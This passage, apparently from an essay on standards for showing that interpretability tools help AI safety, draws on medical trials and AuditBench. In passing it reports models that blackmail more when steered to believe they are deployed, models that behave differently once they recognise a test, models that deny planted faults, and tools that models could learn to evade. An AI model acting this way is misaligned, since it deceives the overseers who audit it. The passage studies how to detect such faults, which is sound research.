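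This makes the task the training target, with the usual risk that the assistant learns to do well on it in an unintended way. The proposal also suggests rewarding assistants for helping people, using a language model to simulate the person. Poché and colleagues found problems with simulated users, so researchers would have to check the simulation first.

### Lindsey's approach and the two scoreboards

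Jack Lindsey leads the five-person Anthropic team behind the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. Google DeepMind asked him to compare his team's methods with its own, and reports that his team starts with an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not especially helpful during the research.

The audit began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further. They could safely optimise how well a vector suppressed test awareness, but not how much misbehaviour it produced. The rate of misbehaviour was the result they were measuring, and if they had selected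 vectors for it, they might simply have found a way to make the model misbehave.

A team that tunes a tool on its proxy task for months can no longer treat success on that task as independent evidence. This is a good reason to keep some outcomes out of the research process, and it applies to Google DeepMind's method too.

Another of Lindsey's projects started with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them their first practical question, whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit might have ended the project. Google DeepMind accepts this but thinks Lindsey's team is unusual, because it has excellent judgement about what to pursue and is among the first to look inside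 each new Anthropic model, where there is nearly always something to find.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh thinks that Google DeepMind's approach combines two standards that don't belong together: what researchers have learned about a model, and whether they improved a chosen measure. The blogger worries that the second will crowd out the first. Interpretability research requires the extra work of studying a model's internals. If it must also beat simpler methods that skip this work, the projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, regardless of what researchers learned from them.

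That is a plausible account of how incentives could go wrong, but the blog's main example is less convincing. The blog argues that natural-language autoencoders may fail on both scoreboards because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activations, and the description may be invented. Being unable to trace descriptions does limit what these tools can teach us about how a model works. But auditing agents found the cause of a model's behaviour more successfully with the tools than without them, so unreliable descriptions can still provide useful leads. The tools did not help with Karvonen's prediction task.

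Researchers do not have to judge their work by a single standard, although yogesh recommends it. They learned from the Sonnet 4.5 audit that test awareness affected the model's behaviour, and the audit also gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a safety score.

### Whether today's tasks reject tools needed later

A more serious objection to proxy tasks is that current models may reveal their secrets too easily when questioned. If simple methods work today, a benchmark will favour them over tools that examine a model's internals. Those methods might fail on future models that can recognise them, and by then researchers might have abandoned the tools that examine internals.

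Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tools have these success rates at finding a hidden fault:

| Model's resistance to questioning | Black-box tool | White-box tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 55% | 48% |
| High | 20% | 45% |

The black-box tool would score 30 points higher than the white-box tool on a benchmark of models with low resistance, but the white-box tool is 25 points better on models with high resistance. To predict this reversal, researchers would need to know how quickly each tool's success falls as resistance rises.

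One commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised this problem for prefilling, arguing that the technique works well now partly because models don't check for it. Researchers could test this by teaching a model about prefilling, either in its prompt or through training on invented documents, and then comparing the tools again. Nanda agreed that a model built to test one specific prediction can be useful, but doubted that open-ended exploration of such models would reveal much about real ones. He preferred to use a real model wherever one showed the problem.

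AuditBench offers weak evidence against the objection. Some of its models were trained more strongly than others to deny their quirks. If the objection were right, white-box tools should have had a larger advantage over chat on those models, but the advantage disappeared. The evidence is weak because the investigator used its tools poorly, and because a model trained to deny a quirk is not planning to deceive.

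The Sonnet 4.5 audit, by contrast, is evidence for looking inside models. Ordinary tests stopped being informative once the model recognised them, and researchers needed access to its activations to make progress. But Google DeepMind notes that the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and that autoencoders did no better, so the audit is not evidence for using elaborate methods.

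White-box tools could also stop working. A commenter on Gao's post warned that using a tool to correct models makes them more likely to evade it, and thought deeper understanding might be more robust. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability has deep problems, such as errors in its best tools, and that these don't look easier to solve than the problems of black-box testing. A fair experiment comparing the two approaches would train some models to resist questioning, others to hide information from probes, and others to do both.

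Researchers could get more direct evidence by repeating the same comparison of tools on each new generation of models. If the ranking on one generation usually predicts the ranking on the next, then results on current tasks are some guide to which tools will work on later models. If elaborate tools keep gaining on simple ones, that would be a reason to fund them before they perform better. The comparison can't cover abilities that no model has yet. Google DeepMind gives the example of models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and thinks it best to wait until researchers know what such models look like. Waiting makes sense if tools are quick to build, but it is risky if they take ten years.

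### What medicine requires of laboratory research

Other scientists expect biologists who study CETP, the protein that torcetrapib blocks, to use proper controls and get repeatable results. The biologists don't have to show that their work saves lives. But when a company wanted doctors to prescribe torcetrapib, it had to find out what happened to patients who took it.

In interpretability, then, the evidence required depends on the claim. Showing that a circuit performs a task requires tests like Gao's, while showing that the same circuit will help auditors catch deceptive models requires testing it with auditors. Ngo, Bau and Gao can therefore defend research that has no downstream task, as long as nobody presents a faithfulness score as evidence of safety.

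Most people in this dispute could probably accept that rule. But Google DeepMind and Ngo mainly disagree about how many researchers should do each kind of work. The rule doesn't settle that, and medicine has no formula for it either.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Human bodies change very little over a decade, so doctors can still learn something about today's patients from old trials of blood pressure drugs. But an AI developer may replace a model several times in the years a confirmatory drug trial takes. Each new model is partly a new context of use, so the old evidence may not apply to it.

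In one respect, models are much easier to study than patients. An AI researcher can copy a model and audit it with and without a tool as many times as the budget allows, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Interpretability researchers can therefore get better evidence than doctors about the model they are studying, but they have less reason to expect that evidence to hold for the next model.

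Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In medicine, measuring a tumour doesn't shrink it, and although patients' expectations can affect how they feel, trial designers control for this by giving the comparison group a placebo. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem for models, because a model that recognises tests will recognise them in both groups. A tool could therefore do well in every trial and fail in real use. A standard copied from medicine would be too lenient in this respect, and researchers would also have to show that the model had not treated the trial as a test.

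The greatest difference between medicine and AI safety is in which outcomes researchers can measure. The researchers in CAST stopped giving patients two heart drugs because they could count deaths. AI safety researchers can't run a trial that counts catastrophes caused by AI, or random audits of the kind Schultzberg recommends. They can measure lesser failures, such as the release of a model that flatters users, and hope that tools that prevent those will also prevent worse ones.

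Doctors make a similar extrapolation when they apply a surrogate to a new kind of drug, and they justify it mainly with biology. The equivalent for AI is an understanding of how models work, so basic research may matter more for AI than for medicine, where a trial can eventually correct a mistaken theory. But doctors also had a plausible theory about irregular heartbeats, and the drugs they prescribed because of it killed patients.

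## Standards for showing that an interpretability method helps safety

Published standards for interpretability mostly cover whether an explanation is accurate, stable and understandable. They only partly cover whether it leads to safer decisions. Medicine's rules for trials can supply much of what is missing. With AI investigators, a trial of one tool is feasible if researchers have enough different faulty models to test it on. Showing that a score can replace such trials is much harder because it requires results from dozens of tools.

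### Five dimensions for evaluating a method

Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate every interpretability method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts ranked as important really affect the behaviour? | Correlation between a part's importance score and the effect of replacing its activations |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do those parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
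| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Effect on the target behaviour, as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Debugging utility |

Debugging utility is the measure closest to a safety outcome:

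P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation).

If engineers fix 12 of 20 errors with explanations and 9 of 20 without them, it is 0.15. This is uplift under another name.

The framework also includes a protocol in which researchers state which model and behaviour they are studying, choose baselines, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings. They then report results on all five dimensions, including failures. This would make it harder to publish only a method's best examples, a practice Barez and colleagues say is common.

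However, the framework doesn't require evidence that the first four dimensions predict debugging utility. Its recommended priorities for sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes and steering vectors don't include debugging utility. For autoencoders, the human interpretability priority is that different annotators describe a feature consistently. The protocol's suggested baselines, such as random directions and individual neurons, all come from inside the model. A method could beat all of them and still be less useful than chatting with the model. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full evaluation takes a lot of resources and that its pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, and they call the framework a starting point.

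Orgad and colleagues use a simpler scheme that comes closer to practical results. They rate research by how concrete an action it recommends and how thoroughly tested that action is. They still consider exploratory work essential to the field, even when it recommends no action. The scheme identifies untested recommendations but doesn't specify how to test them.

### Scientific standards and validity arguments

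Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male", which would not. Both explanations fit text that resembles the training data, and their predictions differ only on text that has one property but not the other, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

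Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, and attention as failing all three standards. These standards are good tests of whether a claim about a model is true, but they don't test whether a true claim helps anyone make a safer decision.

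Other frameworks borrow the idea of validity from psychological testing. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the evidence required should grow with the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim. An AI system that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but it takes far more evidence to conclude that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, if a probe is accurate on some flattering answers, it takes little further evidence to claim that it will be accurate on similar ones, but much more to claim that it will prevent the release of a flattering model.

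The framework includes predictive validity, meaning that a measure predicts later outcomes. This is similar to surrogacy but weaker, because a score can predict which models auditors will catch even if improving the score doesn't help auditors.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe a procedure for finding the weak point in an argument from a measurement to a conclusion. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions needed to draw it from the measurement, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Suppose a new autoencoder has a lower reconstruction error, and its designers conclude that it will help auditors. They are assuming that past reductions in error helped auditors and that the new design will behave like the old ones. The evidence for these assumptions is poor, so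 for now the designers should claim only that the new autoencoder reconstructs activations better.

This procedure identifies the missing evidence but leaves researchers to design the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides 33 detailed guidelines for designing trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on their work. Most of the guidelines could also be used in trials of interpretability tools, but they apply only to human participants, so they don't cover an AI investigator like AuditBench's. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

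### A context of use and grades for scores

The comparison with medical practice suggests further standards, but no research body has adopted them as a set.

Researchers should first name a context of use, meaning the kind of model, the kind of fault, the investigator and the decision. For example, "choosing an autoencoder for an AI agent that looks for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned chat models before release" is specific enough to test, while "finding misalignment" is too broad. Within that context, a score could have one of three grades, adapted from the FDA's.

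| Grade | Evidence | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The score is repeatable and distinguishes real tools from random ones | Guiding the tool developer's own research |
| Reasonably likely | In several controlled comparisons, methods that raised the score also helped investigators | Choosing a tool provisionally, alongside existing tests, with a confirmatory trial under way |
| Validated | Across many methods and target models, effects on the score predict effects on the outcome, including for methods developed later | Choosing a similar tool without a new trial, with random audits |

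Even the lowest grade would exclude some scores in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) proposes a stability check for automated labelling scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, changing one factor that shouldn't matter, such as which language model writes the descriptions. They calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the results that comes from consistent differences between the things they are scoring. The usual threshold for good reliability is 0.75. The smallest reliable difference between two TPP top-50 scores is nearly as large as a typical score, so TPP top-50 would probably struggle to pass.

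For the top grade, the target models should have different faults, planted in different ways. Otherwise the score may predict only how well a tool detects the traces of one training method. No faithfulness or feature-quality score meets this standard for any safety outcome.

### Cheap alternatives and sham tools

A new tool should be tested against the best alternative that takes few resources. In AuditBench, the success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with chat and the best black-box tool. A white-box tool that raised success from 35.5% to 45.5% would improve on chat alone but still be 12.5 points below the black-box tool. Since a developer can use both tools, the most useful comparison is often between the black-box tool alone and the two together.

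Trials should also include a sham tool, like a placebo, that gives investigators plausible but uninformative output, because any extra output might give an investigator new ideas or more confidence. SAE features helped AuditBench's agent discover a hidden bias against AI regulation, but a random list of political topics might have done the same. AuditBench had no sham tool to rule this out.

Research on written explanations offers a precedent. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to judge how inaccurate 60 forecasts of a household's electricity use were. The models saw a forecast with no explanation, with an explanation of that forecast, or with an explanation of a different forecast.

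| What the judges saw | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The explanations made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The real explanations made the judges more confident, and the mismatched ones seemed to raise confidence nearly as much, although that effect fell just short of statistical significance. The content of the real explanations may therefore have had little to do with the extra confidence. People might respond differently from these models.

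In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), the sham condition gives an AI agent a source with the right format and position but a wrong value. In an auditing trial, a sham that gave wrong clues would waste the investigator's time and make the real tool look better than it is. A fairer sham would run the real tool with the same prompts on the original model, before anyone planted the fault. For steering, a random direction of the same strength could serve as the sham, much as Anthropic steered with random features in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit.

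### Blinding, harms and withdrawal

Investigators should not know whether a given model has a fault, what the fault is, or whether their tool is real or a sham. The people who adjust the tool should not know the test faults either, and whoever grades the answers should not know which tool was used.

Before the trial, the researchers should publish a plan that fixes the main outcome, the target models, the tool's settings, the number of runs and the analysis. Without a plan, a team that tries a dozen tools on dozens of models will almost certainly find some combination that looks impressive. The team can still report that result, but as a hypothesis to test in the next trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

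Trials should count harms such as false leads, false alarms about healthy models, and false reassurance. Lukassen and colleagues found false reassurance when they made some forecasts unreliable by altering the data behind them. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. On normal forecasts, they were right 95.0% of the time without explanations and 98.3% with them. If one forecast in ten were unreliable, explanations would halve the number of unreliable forecasts the judges caught but raise overall accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, so reporting only overall accuracy would make the explanations look like a success.

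A different team should then run a confirmatory trial with new faults, planted by a method the first trial did not use. The FDA's experience suggests that this trial should have a deadline and be under way before developers start relying on the tool. If the trial fails or misses the deadline, the researchers should withdraw the claim and developers should stop relying on the tool. Researchers should state which generation of models each claim covers, and the claim should lapse when developers replace those models, unless someone repeats the trial.

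### Planning a trial and calculating its size

Suppose a team has built a tool that describes a model's activations in words. It claims that the tool helps an AI agent find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned chat models. Chat alone succeeds in 35.5% of runs, as in AuditBench, and the team decides that a gain of 10 points would justify the tool's cost. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent runs it needs in each arm, or group, of the trial is

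n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.355 × 0.645 + 0.455 × 0.545) / 0.10² ≈ 374.

A slightly more exact formula gives 377, so the team plans for 380.

For the runs to be fully independent, each would need a different target model, and nobody has that many. AuditBench instead repeated each test 16 times on every target. Runs on the same target tend to have the same result. With chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found some behaviours nearly every time and others hardly ever. Repeating runs therefore multiplies the number needed by

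1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per target and ρ is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between targets. If ρ is 0.4, 16 runs per target multiply the requirement by 7, to 2,660 runs in each arm, or 167 targets. Repeating the runs more often hardly helps. Even with unlimited runs, the team would need 152 targets in each arm.

Testing both arms on the same targets reduces the number sharply, because a target that is hard to audit is hard in both arms. What matters then is how much the tool's benefit varies from target to target. If that variation has a standard deviation of τ, the number of targets is

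(1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 0.6 × 0.477 / 16) / 0.10².

Here 0.6 is 1 − ρ, and 0.477 is the bracketed sum from the first formula. The formula gives 15 targets if the tool helps equally on all of them and 46 if τ is 20 percentage points. Correcting for the small number of targets adds two more in each case.

| Design | Targets in total | Runs in each arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run per target, different targets in each arm | 760 | 380 |
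| 16 runs per target, different targets in each arm | 334 | 2,672 |
| 16 runs per target, same targets, equal benefit on all | 17 | 272 |
| 16 runs per target, same targets, varying benefit | 48 | 768 |

The last row is the most realistic because AuditBench's tools helped greatly with some models and not at all with others. With the stricter threshold of p < 0.005, the team would need about 80 targets. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to people by comparing each participant's decisions with and without explanations in the same interface.

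AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, so they are not 56 independent targets. Sheshadri and colleagues used six of those behaviours to adjust their tools, which leaves eight for a clean test. A team that needs more would have to commission models with new faults.

### Results of the imaginary trial

A second team plants 48 different faults, using several training methods, and prepares 16 healthy models. The agent must decide whether each model has a fault and, if so, identify the fault. The first team publishes its plan and runs five arms on the same targets. All results are invented.

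| What the agent had | Runs that found the fault, out of 768 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat alone | 273 | 35.5% |
| Chat and sham tool | 292 | 38.0% |
| Chat and new tool | 357 | 46.5% |
| Chat and best black-box tool | 445 | 57.9% |
| Chat, best black-box tool and new tool | 468 | 60.9% |

If the benefit varies as much as the team assumed, each difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. The new tool beat chat alone by 11 points and the sham tool by 8.5, so its content helped. Adding it to the black-box tool gave a gain of 3 points, which could easily be chance. The team would need about 500 targets to detect a gain that small reliably, so improving the tool might be better.

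The agent also wrongly reported faults in healthy models more often with the new tool (32% of runs) than with chat alone (20%). Sixteen healthy models are too few to measure this increase precisely, but it belongs in the main results.

The team can now claim that its tool helped this agent find planted faults when the agent had no better tool, but not that the tool makes releases safer. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that random assignment shows what caused a difference in the measured result, but not that the result represents the benefit people care about. Such a trial also tests the tool, the agent and the way they work together as a combination, so a stronger agent would need a new trial. Karvonen and colleagues add that nobody knows whether an improvement in finding planted faults carries over to naturally arising ones.

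The confirmatory trial should therefore use natural faults whose causes researchers can establish, or at least faults created by altering a model's original training data. If the 11-point gain disappears, the team should withdraw its claim.

### Estimating whether a score predicts uplift

This trial tests one tool. To find out whether a score could replace such trials, researchers need both the score and the uplift for many tools. They can then calculate a trial-level R-squared, correcting for noise as Schultzberg does.

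Suppose researchers test 40 tools. Their scores have a variance of 100, of which 10 is noise, and their uplifts have a variance of 25, of which 12 is noise. The covariance between scores and uplifts is 20. Then

uncorrected R² = 20² / (100 × 25) = 0.16

corrected R² = 20² / (90 × 13) = 0.34.

The score is about twice as informative as it first appeared, though still too weak to replace trials on its own.

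The correction assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the uplift, so researchers should measure the two in separate runs. When all the tools share a chat-only baseline, noise in that baseline shifts every uplift equally. It adds nothing to the variance of 25, so researchers shouldn't subtract it from that variance. But it does change the score a tool seems to need to be worth using.

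A correlation measured across only a few tools is imprecise. AuditBench's standalone tests covered nine tools, and with that many, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.90, which is nearly useless. With 40 tools, the interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77. Noise in the measurements would widen both intervals.

Researchers should then use the fitted line to predict the uplift of tools outside the original 40, including some built specifically to raise the score. Schultzberg says his strongest assumption is that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A score validated on autoencoders would therefore need new evidence before anyone used it to choose an activation oracle.

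### The cost of trials and who could run them

AuditBench's agent could write up to 25,000 tokens in a run. With the same limit, an agent would write up to 19 million tokens in each 768-run arm of the imaginary trial and 96 million across all five arms, besides reading the tools' output. A study of 40 tools with 768 runs each would take about 31,000 runs, which is large but not unrealistic given that AuditBench used nearly 12,000. Producing 48 well-concealed faults and checking that each model has its fault may well take more effort than the runs.

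Using human investigators would take far more time. They can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so with one run per target in each arm, the formula gives about 256 targets. The first phase of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, one arm would take about 8,200 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. AI agents will therefore have to do most of the auditing, and people can repeat a small part of it to check that the tools help them too.

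AI developers have the money, the models and access to the activations, but they also have an interest in favourable results. It would be sensible for an independent group to plant the faults and keep the answers secret, while developers and academics submit tools. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a precedent in the late 1980s when it adopted the common task framework after years of overoptimistic promises from AI researchers. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers built their models with public data and DARPA judged the models on unseen data. A university or government institute could do this with open models, but it would need a company's permission to read the activations of closed ones.

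Small teams can't meet all of these standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that its guidelines are demanding, but warns against adopting only some of them, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, fixing a plan in advance gives little protection if the team leaves out some of the outcomes. Small teams could still publish results clearly labelled as exploratory and leave confirmatory trials to larger groups.

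### Claims that need weaker evidence

Much research doesn't need a trial. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes scores that guide development from scores that certify a system as ready. When researchers made new test images for the ImageNet benchmark, image classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores were therefore still useful for choosing between classifiers, even though they overstated accuracy on new images. A researcher who follows a misleading score during development usually wastes their own time, whereas a developer who relies on one to release an unsafe system harms people who had no say in the decision.

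A team can therefore reasonably use a candidate score to choose its next autoencoder design, provided the score ranks designs correctly. But Chanin found that different metrics hardly agreed on how to rank similar autoencoders.

Claims about how a model works need only tests on the model itself, such as removing a direction that supposedly controls refusal and seeing whether the model still refuses. Probes that filter requests don't need an auditing trial either, because developers can measure how many attacks the probes miss and how many harmless requests they block. The attacks used in these measurements need to resemble the ones the filter will face.

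It also takes little evidence to show that a tool has found a particular fault. Once engineers have confirmed the fault by other means, it doesn't matter whether the tool usually works. It takes far more evidence to justify concluding that a model has no faults when a tool finds none. Suppose that one model in ten has a fault, and that the agent in the imaginary trial passes every model whose fault it fails to identify. After one run with the new tool, a model that passes still has an 8.0% chance of being faulty, compared with 8.2% with chat alone.
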